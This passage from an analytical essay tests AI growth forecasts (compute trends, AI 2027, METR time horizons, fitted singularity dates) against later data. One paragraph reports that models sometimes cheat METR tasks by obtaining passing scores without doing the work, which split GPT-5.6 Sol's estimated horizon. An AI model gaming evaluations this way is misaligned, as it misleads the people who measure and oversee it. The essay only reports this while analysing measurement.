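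Construction schedules leave out the time needed for approvals. US federal environmental reviews, which a new chip plant may face, took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expected these reviews to matter less under the current government. Epoch AI also lists a planned data centre only once construction has started, so its list for 2028 excludes projects still waiting for a permit or a grid connection. The list may therefore miss some capacity that companies could still finish by then, although at the usual build times they would have to start soon.

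Money could also limit growth. Spending on AI data centres and their equipment made up 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. If this spending grew 1.77-fold a year, it would pass 4% of GDP in early 2028. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of the five largest cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep expanding.

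There is a good case that they will. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and in November its *AI chips* still described demand for chips as exceeding supply. Companies have also spent more than they planned. Amazon raised its 2026 plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026), and Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its plan to $195–205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026). Epoch AI concluded in its study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

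That is a strong argument that growth won't stop for lack of buyers, but a weaker one that growth will accelerate, because if memory is in short supply, extra demand raises prices before it raises capacity.

### Growth rates for 2027 and 2028

The table starts each series at its recent growth rate and shows yearly growth under four models. The hyperbola has an exponent of 10. The S-curve assumes, only for illustration, that each series is at a tenth of its ceiling at the end of 2026. The last column applies the simple lead-time rule from the start of 2027, with a year of delay per tenfold increase.

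| Series | Exponential, both years | Hyperbola, 2027 and 2028 | S-curve, 2027 and 2028 | Longer lead times, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip capacity sold | 2.5 | 2.6, 2.9 | 2.4, 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Power of the largest site | 2.3 | 2.4, 2.6 | 2.2, 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Cloud companies' capital spending | 1.8 | 1.8, 1.9 | 1.7, 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | 2.0 | 2.1, 2.2 | 1.9, 1.8 | 1.7 |

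A double exponential with the same starting acceleration gives the same figures as the hyperbola to one decimal place. A piecewise exponential gives the same figures as the exponential unless there is another break.

For chip capacity, this hyperbola has a singularity in late 2037. By the end of 2028, yearly sales would be only about 21% higher on the hyperbola than on the exponential. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Errors that recur every year, such as a price that is always too high, cancel out when growth rates are calculated, but a 21% gap would still be hard to detect.

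An earlier singularity would be much easier to test. With an exponent of 5, the singularity moves to mid-2032, and capacity sold must grow 2.8-fold in 2027 and 3.6-fold in 2028. If sales instead grew 2.5-fold in each of those years, they would end up more than a third below that curve. A slowdown would be just as easy to detect, because under the lead-time rule sales at the end of 2028 would be about 40% below the exponential.

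Chip capacity is the best of the four series for this test, because a price rise can't increase it and no single building can dominate it. The largest site's power is already unlikely to match any of the figures in its row for 2027 and 2028 as a whole, since the sites now under construction imply growth of only about 1.5-fold a year through mid-2028.

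## Forecasts of AI compute graded against later data

It is too early to score growth forecasts for 2027 and 2028, but three older projections of AI compute, from 2018, 2024 and 2025, can be compared with later data. All three extrapolate exponential or near-exponential growth. They show how far a forecast without a singularity date can miss, and how much its score depends on the grader's choices.

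### OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) reported a 3.4-month doubling time for training compute, or growth of about 11.5-fold a year. The largest increase it reported was 300,000-fold, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, which comes to about 5 × 10^17 FLOP if the cards ran at a third of their rated speed. AlphaGo Zero would then have used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

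OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend wouldn't continue "in the short term", and gave reasons why it might, such as new AI chips and large corporate budgets. It thought the trend could last several more years with enough economic incentive, but warned that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a training run and that past trends can't show how long growth will last. It didn't commit to a level or a date, so the line beyond 2018 is a reader's extrapolation. Extending the line from AlphaGo Zero to the release dates of two later models gives these results.

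| Model | Trend predicts (FLOP) | Later estimate (FLOP) | Miss in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 8 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^25 | 3.6 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 2.4 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.7 |

The trend overshoots GPT-4's training compute about 4,000-fold and Grok 4's almost 50,000-fold. OpenAI's text rounds the growth rate to tenfold a year, which would reduce the misses to 3.3 and 4.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Errors in the 2018 estimates matter even less, because OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

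Part of the forecast's error comes from its starting point, since AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large run for its time. Even 4-fold annual growth from AlphaGo Zero would have reached 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP by GPT-4's release, which is 1.1 orders of magnitude too high. The other 2.5 orders of magnitude come from the forecast's growth rate.

Compute fell behind the trend in OpenAI's "AI and Compute" almost immediately. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Alex Lyzhov estimated that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. However, OpenAI had hedged so heavily that it's hard to call this a failed forecast.

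The reasons for the fast growth also suggested that it couldn't last. OpenAI attributed it mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most runs between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight graphics cards, while a later automated search for better neural networks used 800. A large company can afford to go from eight cards to 800, but not to repeat that hundredfold increase a few more times.

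On OpenAI's own trend, spending on the largest training runs would have reached the world's hardware budget in about six years, although OpenAI concluded that absolute limits were far away. It put the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 at single-digit millions of dollars and the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. If computing became 1.49 times cheaper each year, spending had to grow 7.8-fold a year to stay on the trend, rising from $5 million to $1 trillion by early 2024. Less than two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that growth at this pace would soon become unaffordable.

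### Epoch AI's projection from GPT-3

Epoch AI tested its 2024 growth rate of 4- to 5-fold a year by projecting forward from GPT-3 (May 2020, 3 × 10^23 FLOP) to the largest models it had estimates for. It fitted two of the growth rates in this table, 3.2-fold and 6.9-fold, only to models released before June 2020.

| Growth per year | GPT-4 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (notable models before June 2020) | 8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
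| 4-fold | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5-fold | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 6.9-fold (frontier models before June 2020) | 7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual compute | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

The middle two rates are off by at most a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. But Epoch AI fitted them to data up to May 2024, which included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the comparison is a consistency check rather than a hindcast.

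A forecaster in June 2020 would have projected annual growth of 3.2-fold or 6.9-fold, depending on whether they looked at all notable models or only at the frontier. The resulting predictions of training compute differ by a factor of about 8 for GPT-4 and about 15 for Gemini Ultra. The actual values lie near the middle of both ranges. Epoch AI's description of the wider projection as reasonably consistent with the two models is fair, but the projection would have been a poor guide to how large a cluster to build.

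Grok 4 is a better test because it came out after Epoch AI had fitted the trend. Starting from Gemini Ultra, growth of 4-fold a year predicts 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, and 5-fold predicts 6.5 × 10^26. Grok 4's estimated training compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which falls within that range, though this test covers only one model and nineteen months.

Epoch AI ran a similar check on its 2022 finding that the compute of notable models grew about 4-fold a year. Among models released between February 2022 and May 2024, compute grew 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. That interval includes both OpenAI's 2018 rate of 11.5-fold and growth little faster than Moore's law, so two years of scattered data would have been consistent with almost any forecast.

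### AI 2027's compute forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its figures for computing power come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025).

Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year, with better chips contributing 1.35-fold and more chips 1.65-fold. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit growth in the number of chips. The leading company's share of the stock would grow about 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold.

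The training runs follow from these shares. For Agent-1, OpenBrain's second model, Dean assumed a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents, 9% of it at the leading company and 40% of that used for training. That leaves about 650,000 H100-equivalents. If they run for eight months at 30% of 10^15 operations per second each, they perform

650,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × (2.1 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 4 × 10^27 FLOP

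Dean considered the forecasts of chip production and ownership relatively well informed, but called the breakdown of how a company uses its chips a best guess. The size of a training run depends on both how many chips the company has and how it uses them.

The scenario's compute forecast is close to exponential. The world's stock of AI compute grows 2.1-fold in 2025, 2.2-fold in 2026 and 2.5-fold in 2027, when AI starts to help design chips. Total training compute rises from 10^27 FLOP for Agent-0 in May 2025 to about 4 × 10^28 for Agent-4 in December 2027, or 4.2-fold a year. Beyond 2027, Dean expected limits on wafer production to slow growth in the number of chips from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. The explosion of AI capabilities at the end of the scenario comes from better algorithms, so a correct compute forecast would not be evidence that the explosion is coming.

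In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that overall progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Compute, which accounted for 7 of the 15 quantitative predictions, was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The table compares Dean's main figures with outside estimates.

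| Quantity | Forecast | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 16 million in operation |
| Leading company's growth | 3.4-fold a year in compute | 3-fold a year in power (OpenAI, 2023–2025) |
| Largest run finished by May 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, released July 2025) |
| Largest run finished by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 (still Grok 4) |

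Dean's forecast for the world's AI chips was very good, though probably too low. It put the total at 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the total will reach roughly 55 million if sales grow 2.5-fold that year. Dean also correctly named memory as a bottleneck. A memory shortage followed in 2026, even though chip capacity grew faster than forecast.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's power capacity in 2025 at 1.9 GW. Compute has grown faster than power because newer chips do more with each watt. If OpenAI's chips became 1.34 times as energy-efficient each year, like those in other leading clusters, its compute grew about 4-fold a year. Dean expected the leading company to need around 10 GW by December 2027, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, OpenAI expects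 its power capacity to grow more slowly after 2025, at about 2.5-fold a year.

The forecast was clearly least accurate on the largest training run. Grok 4's training compute was 0.3 orders of magnitude below Agent-0's and 0.9 below Agent-1's. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Dean dated runs by when training ended and companies may release a model months later. But the highest estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, less than half of what Agent-1 was forecast to have used by February.

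OpenAI's total compute grew at least as fast as Dean expected, while the largest known run grew much more slowly. The most likely source of the error is Dean's assumption that a company would use 40% of its chips for training, all on one model. OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on experiments.

Graders disagree even about this item. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5 (February 2025), but they stressed that secrecy made this very uncertain. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier outside assessment, had found Agent-0's 10^27 FLOP increasingly plausible, while noting that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. No company has published the figure, so graders have to decide how to score the prediction without knowing the outcome.

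### Why the scores differ

For a quantity forecast to grow exponentially, "percent of pace" is the share of the predicted logarithmic growth that actually happened, so a score of 65% does not mean a 35% error in the quantity itself. That error grows over time even if the score stays the same. If compute is forecast to grow 5-fold a year and grows at 75% of that pace, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 7.5 after five.

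The 2018 trend gives a more extreme example. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, compute grew by 2.1 orders of magnitude where the trend implied 5.7, or 37% of the implied pace. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, it grew by 3.5 where the trend implied 8.2, or 43%. The trend did better on Grok 4 by percent of pace, but its overestimate of compute rose from 3.6 to 4.7 orders of magnitude, a more than tenfold increase. The logarithmic error is the better measure for planning how many chips to build or how much power to supply.

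Percent of pace also depends heavily on the baseline. The growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 is 61% of what Agent-1 required by February 2026, but the figure may be close to zero with GPT-4.5 as the baseline, if Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess is right.

The forecast for the world's chip stock has the same problem in the other direction. Dean put the stock at 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. From that baseline, growth in 2025 was 114% of the predicted pace measured by chips sold, or 84% measured by chips in operation. But if the stock grew 3.3-fold in 2025, its average rate since 2022, it must have started the year at only about 6 million, and growth was 159% of the predicted pace. Dean's forecast of the level at the end of 2025 may therefore have been right partly because the baseline was too high and the predicted growth too low.

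A revised baseline also lowered the scenario's score for how much AI speeds up AI research. After publishing the scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo reduced their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025, so the speed-up had hardly grown from the original baseline, although AI Futures Project explained to a reader that it had grown significantly during the year.

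Forecasts can change too. OpenAI's 2018 post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, later corrected to 3.4, and AI Impacts preserved the original wording. The correction changes the compute predicted for Grok 4's release date by a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI changed its definition of a frontier model between 2022 and 2024, and the new definition gives noticeably faster growth. Comparing a forecast made under the old definition with the new series would therefore show an acceleration caused by the change in definition. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at either 104% or 66% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, depending on whether the prediction is taken from the published graph or the model behind it. The two didn't match because the graph contained an error.

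The overall score also depends on how the items are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because so many of the predictions were about compute, which they considered a less central measure of progress than AI capabilities. That preference is reasonable for judging how soon powerful AI might arrive, but neither method measures the accuracy of the compute forecast itself.

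Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the overall score from 65% to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as the working figure. It also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 as out of date, and left out the compute budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company for lack of data. Dropping compute predictions that were mostly on pace would lower the average, while dropping a benchmark that had improved slowly would raise it. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up, and it contains little information about compute.

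A forecast's grade also depends on its deadline. In 2023 the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, forecast that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. A year later it marked the prediction a miss, but spending on a single model has since passed that amount. Since training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, a forecast that is one year early is too high by about half an order of magnitude. That error is smaller than the scenario's error for Agent-1, but both count as misses under strict yes-or-no grading.

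Most of these graders scored their own work. Epoch AI produced both the trend and the compute estimates used to test it. Self-grading isn't necessarily lenient. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of their scores and chose the less flattering average. Outside graders can also be more generous than the forecasters. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85%. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the actual best as 74.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* reported 80% for the same model, probably from a setting that allowed it extra computing time, and called the forecast remarkably close.

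### Missed exponentials and hyperbolas

OpenAI's trend missed mainly because it was based on only five years of data, ending with an unusually large run. Farmer and Lafond's error formula estimates how far off a forecast from such a short record is likely to be. If K, the size of the yearly shocks, is between 0.7 and 1.2, a forecast based on five yearly changes should typically miss by 1.4 to 2.5 orders of magnitude after 5.4 years, the time from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4. With fifteen yearly changes, the typical miss falls to between 0.9 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. The actual miss of 3.6 orders of magnitude was large even for a short record, but the shortness of the record makes it less surprising.

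The miss rules out any hyperbola that passed through AlphaGo Zero and was already growing 11.5-fold a year, because it would have stayed above OpenAI's line from then on and missed by even more. But a hyperbola that grew more slowly at first can still fit. One with an exponent of 20 and 4-fold annual growth at Grok 4's release would have been growing only 2.5-fold a year in October 2017. It rises about 5,300-fold between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, compared with an estimated 3,300-fold, an error of only 0.2 orders of magnitude.

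The hyperbola's growth rate comes from data that nobody had in 2017, so this is not a success for it. It shows only that the failure of a fast exponential does not rule out slower hyperbolas. The slowdown in frontier compute around 2018 is stronger evidence against them.

A direct test would need a hyperbola that someone could have fitted at the time. OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. If each doubling time is plotted at the middle of its period, a straight line through the two points reaches zero at about the start of 2020. This crude hyperbola therefore failed within two years of OpenAI's original post. OpenAI described the record as two distinct eras, which is a piecewise exponential.

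Percent of pace would be a particularly poor way to score a hyperbola. Lifland and Kokotajlo use the score to stretch the rest of their scenario over a longer period, which keeps its shape. Stretching a hyperbola in the same way would postpone the singularity but not remove it. Suppose a forecaster predicts a hyperbola with an exponent of 20 that starts at 5-fold annual growth and reaches a singularity after 12.4 years, but compute actually keeps growing 5-fold a year. After one year, compute has reached the level predicted for 0.96 years, a pace of 96%. After five years, the pace is 82% and the stretched forecast puts the singularity about 15 years after the start. After ten years, the pace is 69% and the forecast singularity has moved to about 18 years after the start. A pace that keeps falling is a sign that the curve has the wrong shape, so a grader should report how the score has changed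 as well as its latest value.

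## Singularity dates fitted to AI performance

In August 2025 a LessWrong post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, fitted several hyperbolas to measurements of AI performance rather than compute use. The earliest singularity date from these fits was three months away. An essay published in early 2026 fitted five other measures of AI progress and calculated a specific day in 2034 for the singularity.

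### METR's time horizon

The 2025 post used data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long human experts take to do the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's speed, as models usually finish much faster than people do.

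As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR finds the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^s]

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, h is the horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and s sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

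*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the time horizons of models released up to March 2025, but an exponential fitted much better than either.

The method becomes unreliable once a model can do most of the longest tasks. If those tasks take 16 hours and s is 1, a model that completes 80% of them has a horizon of 64 hours, and one that completes 90% has a horizon of 144 hours. A few extra successes more than double the estimate, and the test has no tasks of that length to check it against. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

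### The hyperbolas of August 2025

The post took the idea of a hyperbola from condensed matter physics, where some quantities rise towards infinity as a material approaches a critical point. It fitted the curve to METR's horizons up to the newly released GPT-5, with the exponent q fixed at several values. The singularity date was 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2, and 15 November 2026 for q = 3. The post reported that even the q = 1 curve had a third of the exponential's squared error.

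A reader of the author's shared code found that this comparison was wrong. The author had fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in hours, but the exponential by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of hours. In hours, a 20% miss on a 2.3-hour horizon counts about 530 times as much as the same miss on a six-minute horizon. The exponential therefore had a large error in hours mainly because the author had broken the rule of fitting all the curves on one scale.

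When the reader fitted both curves to the raw values, the total error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author checked this, agreed, and added a note to the post that the hyperbola had no experimental confirmation so far.

The corrected errors are only weak evidence against the hyperbola. With q fixed, both curves have two adjustable parameters, so neither needs an extra penalty for complexity. If there were a dozen data points, the gap in error would make the data about five times as probable under the exponential as under the hyperbola. Most of the error in hours also comes from the last few models, so the ranking depends on very little data.

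The post's own results gave a reason to doubt the early dates. The fit kept improving as q rose, and a hyperbola with a very large q is almost an exponential. The author capped q at 3 because of an argument attributed to METR's Nikola Jurkovic that a model able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability could do any cognitive task. If so, the singularity should come within a few months of models reaching a one-month horizon, and a larger q puts it too long after that. Jurkovic replied in the comments that he hadn't meant this. Without the cap, the fits gave no reason to prefer a near date to a distant one.

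### The dates against later measurements

For each exponent, the post also gives the time between a one-month horizon and the singularity, so each curve has an earlier deadline that is easier to test. The curves match GPT-5's measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes only if a month means about 167 working hours. With t_m for the date of the one-month horizon, the predicted horizon in hours is then

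h = 167 × [(t_s − t_m) / (t_s − t)]^q

The table applies this formula to the release dates of two later models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For the exponential, it uses the reader's corrected fit, which doubles every four and a half months.

| Curve | One-month horizon | Singularity date | Hours on 5 February 2026 | Hours on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 5 Nov 2025 | 6 Nov 2025 | date passed | date passed |
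| q = 2 | 4 Apr 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 21 | date passed |
| q = 3 | 27 Jul 2026 | 15 Nov 2026 | 10 | 580 |
| q = 4 | 16 Oct 2026 | 29 May 2027 | 8 | 83 |
| q = 5 | 14 Dec 2026 | 11 Dec 2027 | 7 | 48 |
| Exponential | Dec 2027 | none | 6 | 16 |
| Measured | – | – | about 12 (Opus 4.6) | about 40 (Astra) |

The curve with q = 1 failed almost immediately. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 less than three weeks after the curve's singularity date, and METR estimated the model's time horizon at a little over five hours.

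In February 2026, by contrast, the curve with q = 3 looked very good. It predicted 10 hours for Opus 4.6, closer to the measured 12 than the exponential's 6. In April it predicted about 21 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR estimated at least 16. But that estimate could hardly have contradicted any of the curves. For example, it is also consistent with the q = 2 curve's prediction of about 200 hours.

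METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was even less decisive. Models sometimes cheat by getting a passing score without doing the task, and Sol's horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. With s = 1, as in the earlier example, those horizons correspond to completing 41% and 94% of 16-hour tasks. The lower horizon would put Sol far below the q = 3 curve, which had reached about 86 hours by the end of June, and the higher one would put it far above. By the summer of 2026, time horizons alone had therefore ruled out q = 1 but left q = 2 and every higher exponent undecided.

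METR added longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the q = 3 curve overestimated Astra's horizon about 15-fold. The q = 2 curve reached infinity four months before Astra came out. The new measurement refutes both curves unless it is badly wrong.

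The curve with q = 4 gives a horizon about twice as long as Astra's, and it predicted a public model with a one-month horizon by 16 October. The reports of the November update mention no such model. However, METR doesn't test every model, and a single horizon estimate could plausibly be off by a factor of two, so q = 4 is unlikely but not ruled out.

Whether q = 5 predicts better than the exponential depends on the version of the tests. It predicts 48 hours, which is closer to Astra's horizon of 40 hours than the exponential's prediction of 16. But the post used METR's original tasks, and GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214 on the larger set that METR (2026) released in January. If the newer tests raise Astra's horizon by the same proportion, the comparable figure is about 26 hours, which is slightly closer to the exponential's prediction.

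Growth rates are again a better test than levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied every horizon equally would change the one-month dates but not the singularity dates.

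From Opus 4.6 to Astra, the measured horizon doubled about every four months, but the q = 5 curve required a doubling every two and a half months. This counts against q = 5, although both horizons are rounded and come from different sets of tasks. An exponential that has become steeper fits better. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, estimates growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate as reported in November. If growth were hyperbolic, the doubling time should have fallen in the meantime.

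In the post, a singularity in the time horizon meant that AI could do any task a professional software engineer can do, not necessarily that it could make research breakthroughs. AI had not reached that level by the q = 3 date. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), coding agents working alone completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 23% and 13% in March. Fitting the logistic curve to the middle of each range gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. These horizons are much shorter than METR's because the tasks are different.

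Tasks that need judgment are harder still. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the results useful.

### A singularity in a count of papers

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, began with five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
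- the number of tokens a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot
- the number of papers about "emergent" AI behaviour in the past twelve months

The essay is partly a joke, complete with a countdown accurate to the millisecond, but Pedersen describes the method in enough detail to check it. For each measure he fitted

x = k / (t_s − t) + c

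which is a hyperbola with q = 1 plus a constant. He tried many singularity dates and looked for one that fitted better than the dates on either side. Four of the measures had no such date, because the fit kept improving as the date moved later and the curve straightened into a line. Only the count of papers had a best date, in 2034, so Pedersen used that measure alone.

Choosing the measure after seeing the fits makes a date very likely even if no singularity exists. The Copilot series has only two data points, which any of these curves fits perfectly, so four measures could produce a date. If all four really rise in a straight line with independent noise, the noise will bend each series slightly upwards about half the time. Any upward bend produces a best-fit date, though it may be centuries away, so at least one of the four will have a date in about 15 cases out of 16. Pedersen's 95% confidence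 interval doesn't account for this, because it starts from the series he had already selected.

The test also compares the hyperbola only with a straight line, and not with an exponential, which bends upwards too. If a series grows at a continuous rate g, this hyperbola matches its bend best when the singularity is about 2/g years after the middle of the data. Fitting it to a count of papers that grew by 20% a year forever would therefore give a singularity about eleven years after the middle of the record. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, to stop one very cheap model from dominating the series, and that step turns exponential growth into a straight line. He didn't do the same for the papers, so the two results may differ because of the scale he used and not because of the growth.

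Pedersen acknowledged that the date depended on one series, the papers. When he dropped it, the date moved to the end of his search range, while dropping any other measure changed nothing. The date also stayed exactly the same when he corrected three MMLU scores that another reader had found to be wrong. He concluded that human attention was accelerating while machines improved steadily. The claim about machines is doubtful, since MMLU scores can't exceed 100% and taking the logarithm of tokens per dollar turns any exponential rise into a straight line.

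New data will not be able to test his date for years. The time-dependent part of the curve only doubles between 2026 and 2030, which is equivalent to steady growth of about 19% a year.

Reporting all the measures together would have been more informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress on three measures of AI capability but not on a fourth. It notes that the three mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have focused their training.

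### From performance to compute

Pedersen's essay gives no information about the growth of compute, because none of its five measures is an amount of computing. But Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the growth rate of the time horizon should be proportional to that of compute.

Their argument has two steps. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and a fixed percentage increase in that product raises the horizon by a fixed percentage. Better algorithms in turn come from experiments, which also need compute. After a short adjustment, the growth rate of efficiency becomes proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, then

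growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

for some constant c. OpenAI's horizon and research compute grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so c is close to 1. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, although it flattened slightly at the top. They don't consider two families decisive.

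If the relationship held exactly, a singularity in the horizon would require one in compute on the same date, with an exponent of q/c, so compute growth provides another test of the 2025 curves. With c = 1, the curve with q = 5 would have required research compute to be growing about 50-fold a year when Astra came out, and the curve with q = 3 would have required more than three-million-fold growth a year. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4-fold a year. Under this model, the compute data therefore rule out q = 5, which the horizon measurements do not.

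But the proportional relationship no longer seems to hold. The horizon's growth rose from about threefold to tenfold a year, nearly doubling its continuous growth rate. To keep pace, compute growth would have had to rise from 4.5-fold to about 18-fold a year, and no record of compute shows anything like that. Whitfill and colleagues projected a one-month horizon in 2029 if compute kept to its trend and in 2033 if it slowed as OpenAI's spending plans implied. At the rate reported in November 2026, the horizon would reach a month in about April 2027.

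The model assumes that compute, not human or AI labour, limits research. This excludes the possibility that extra labour could speed up algorithmic progress without a matching rise in compute, and so rules out a singularity driven by software alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

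The time horizon also has a less stable unit than compute, because a FLOP is the same every year but some tenfold increases in task length are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model series that improved at a steady pace would pass quickly through the easy range and then appear to slow down. The horizons in the 2025 post cross that range, so some of the bend that a hyperbola is fitted to could come from the choice of unit.

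## Testing the feedback loop behind the growth

A fitted curve can give a singularity date without explaining the growth. The alternative is to study the process that might produce a singularity and estimate whether it is strong enough to do so. For AI, that process is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems. In the software loop, AI improves its own algorithms while the number of chips stays the same. In the compute loop, AI designs better chips or earns money to buy more of them.

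Records of chips and data centres would show only the compute loop. The software loop could run at full strength without any change to them, and would show up only in how much AI systems achieve with the same compute.

### The condition for a software singularity

Ord starts from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means how much work AI software does with a given amount of compute. L is research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above zero, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

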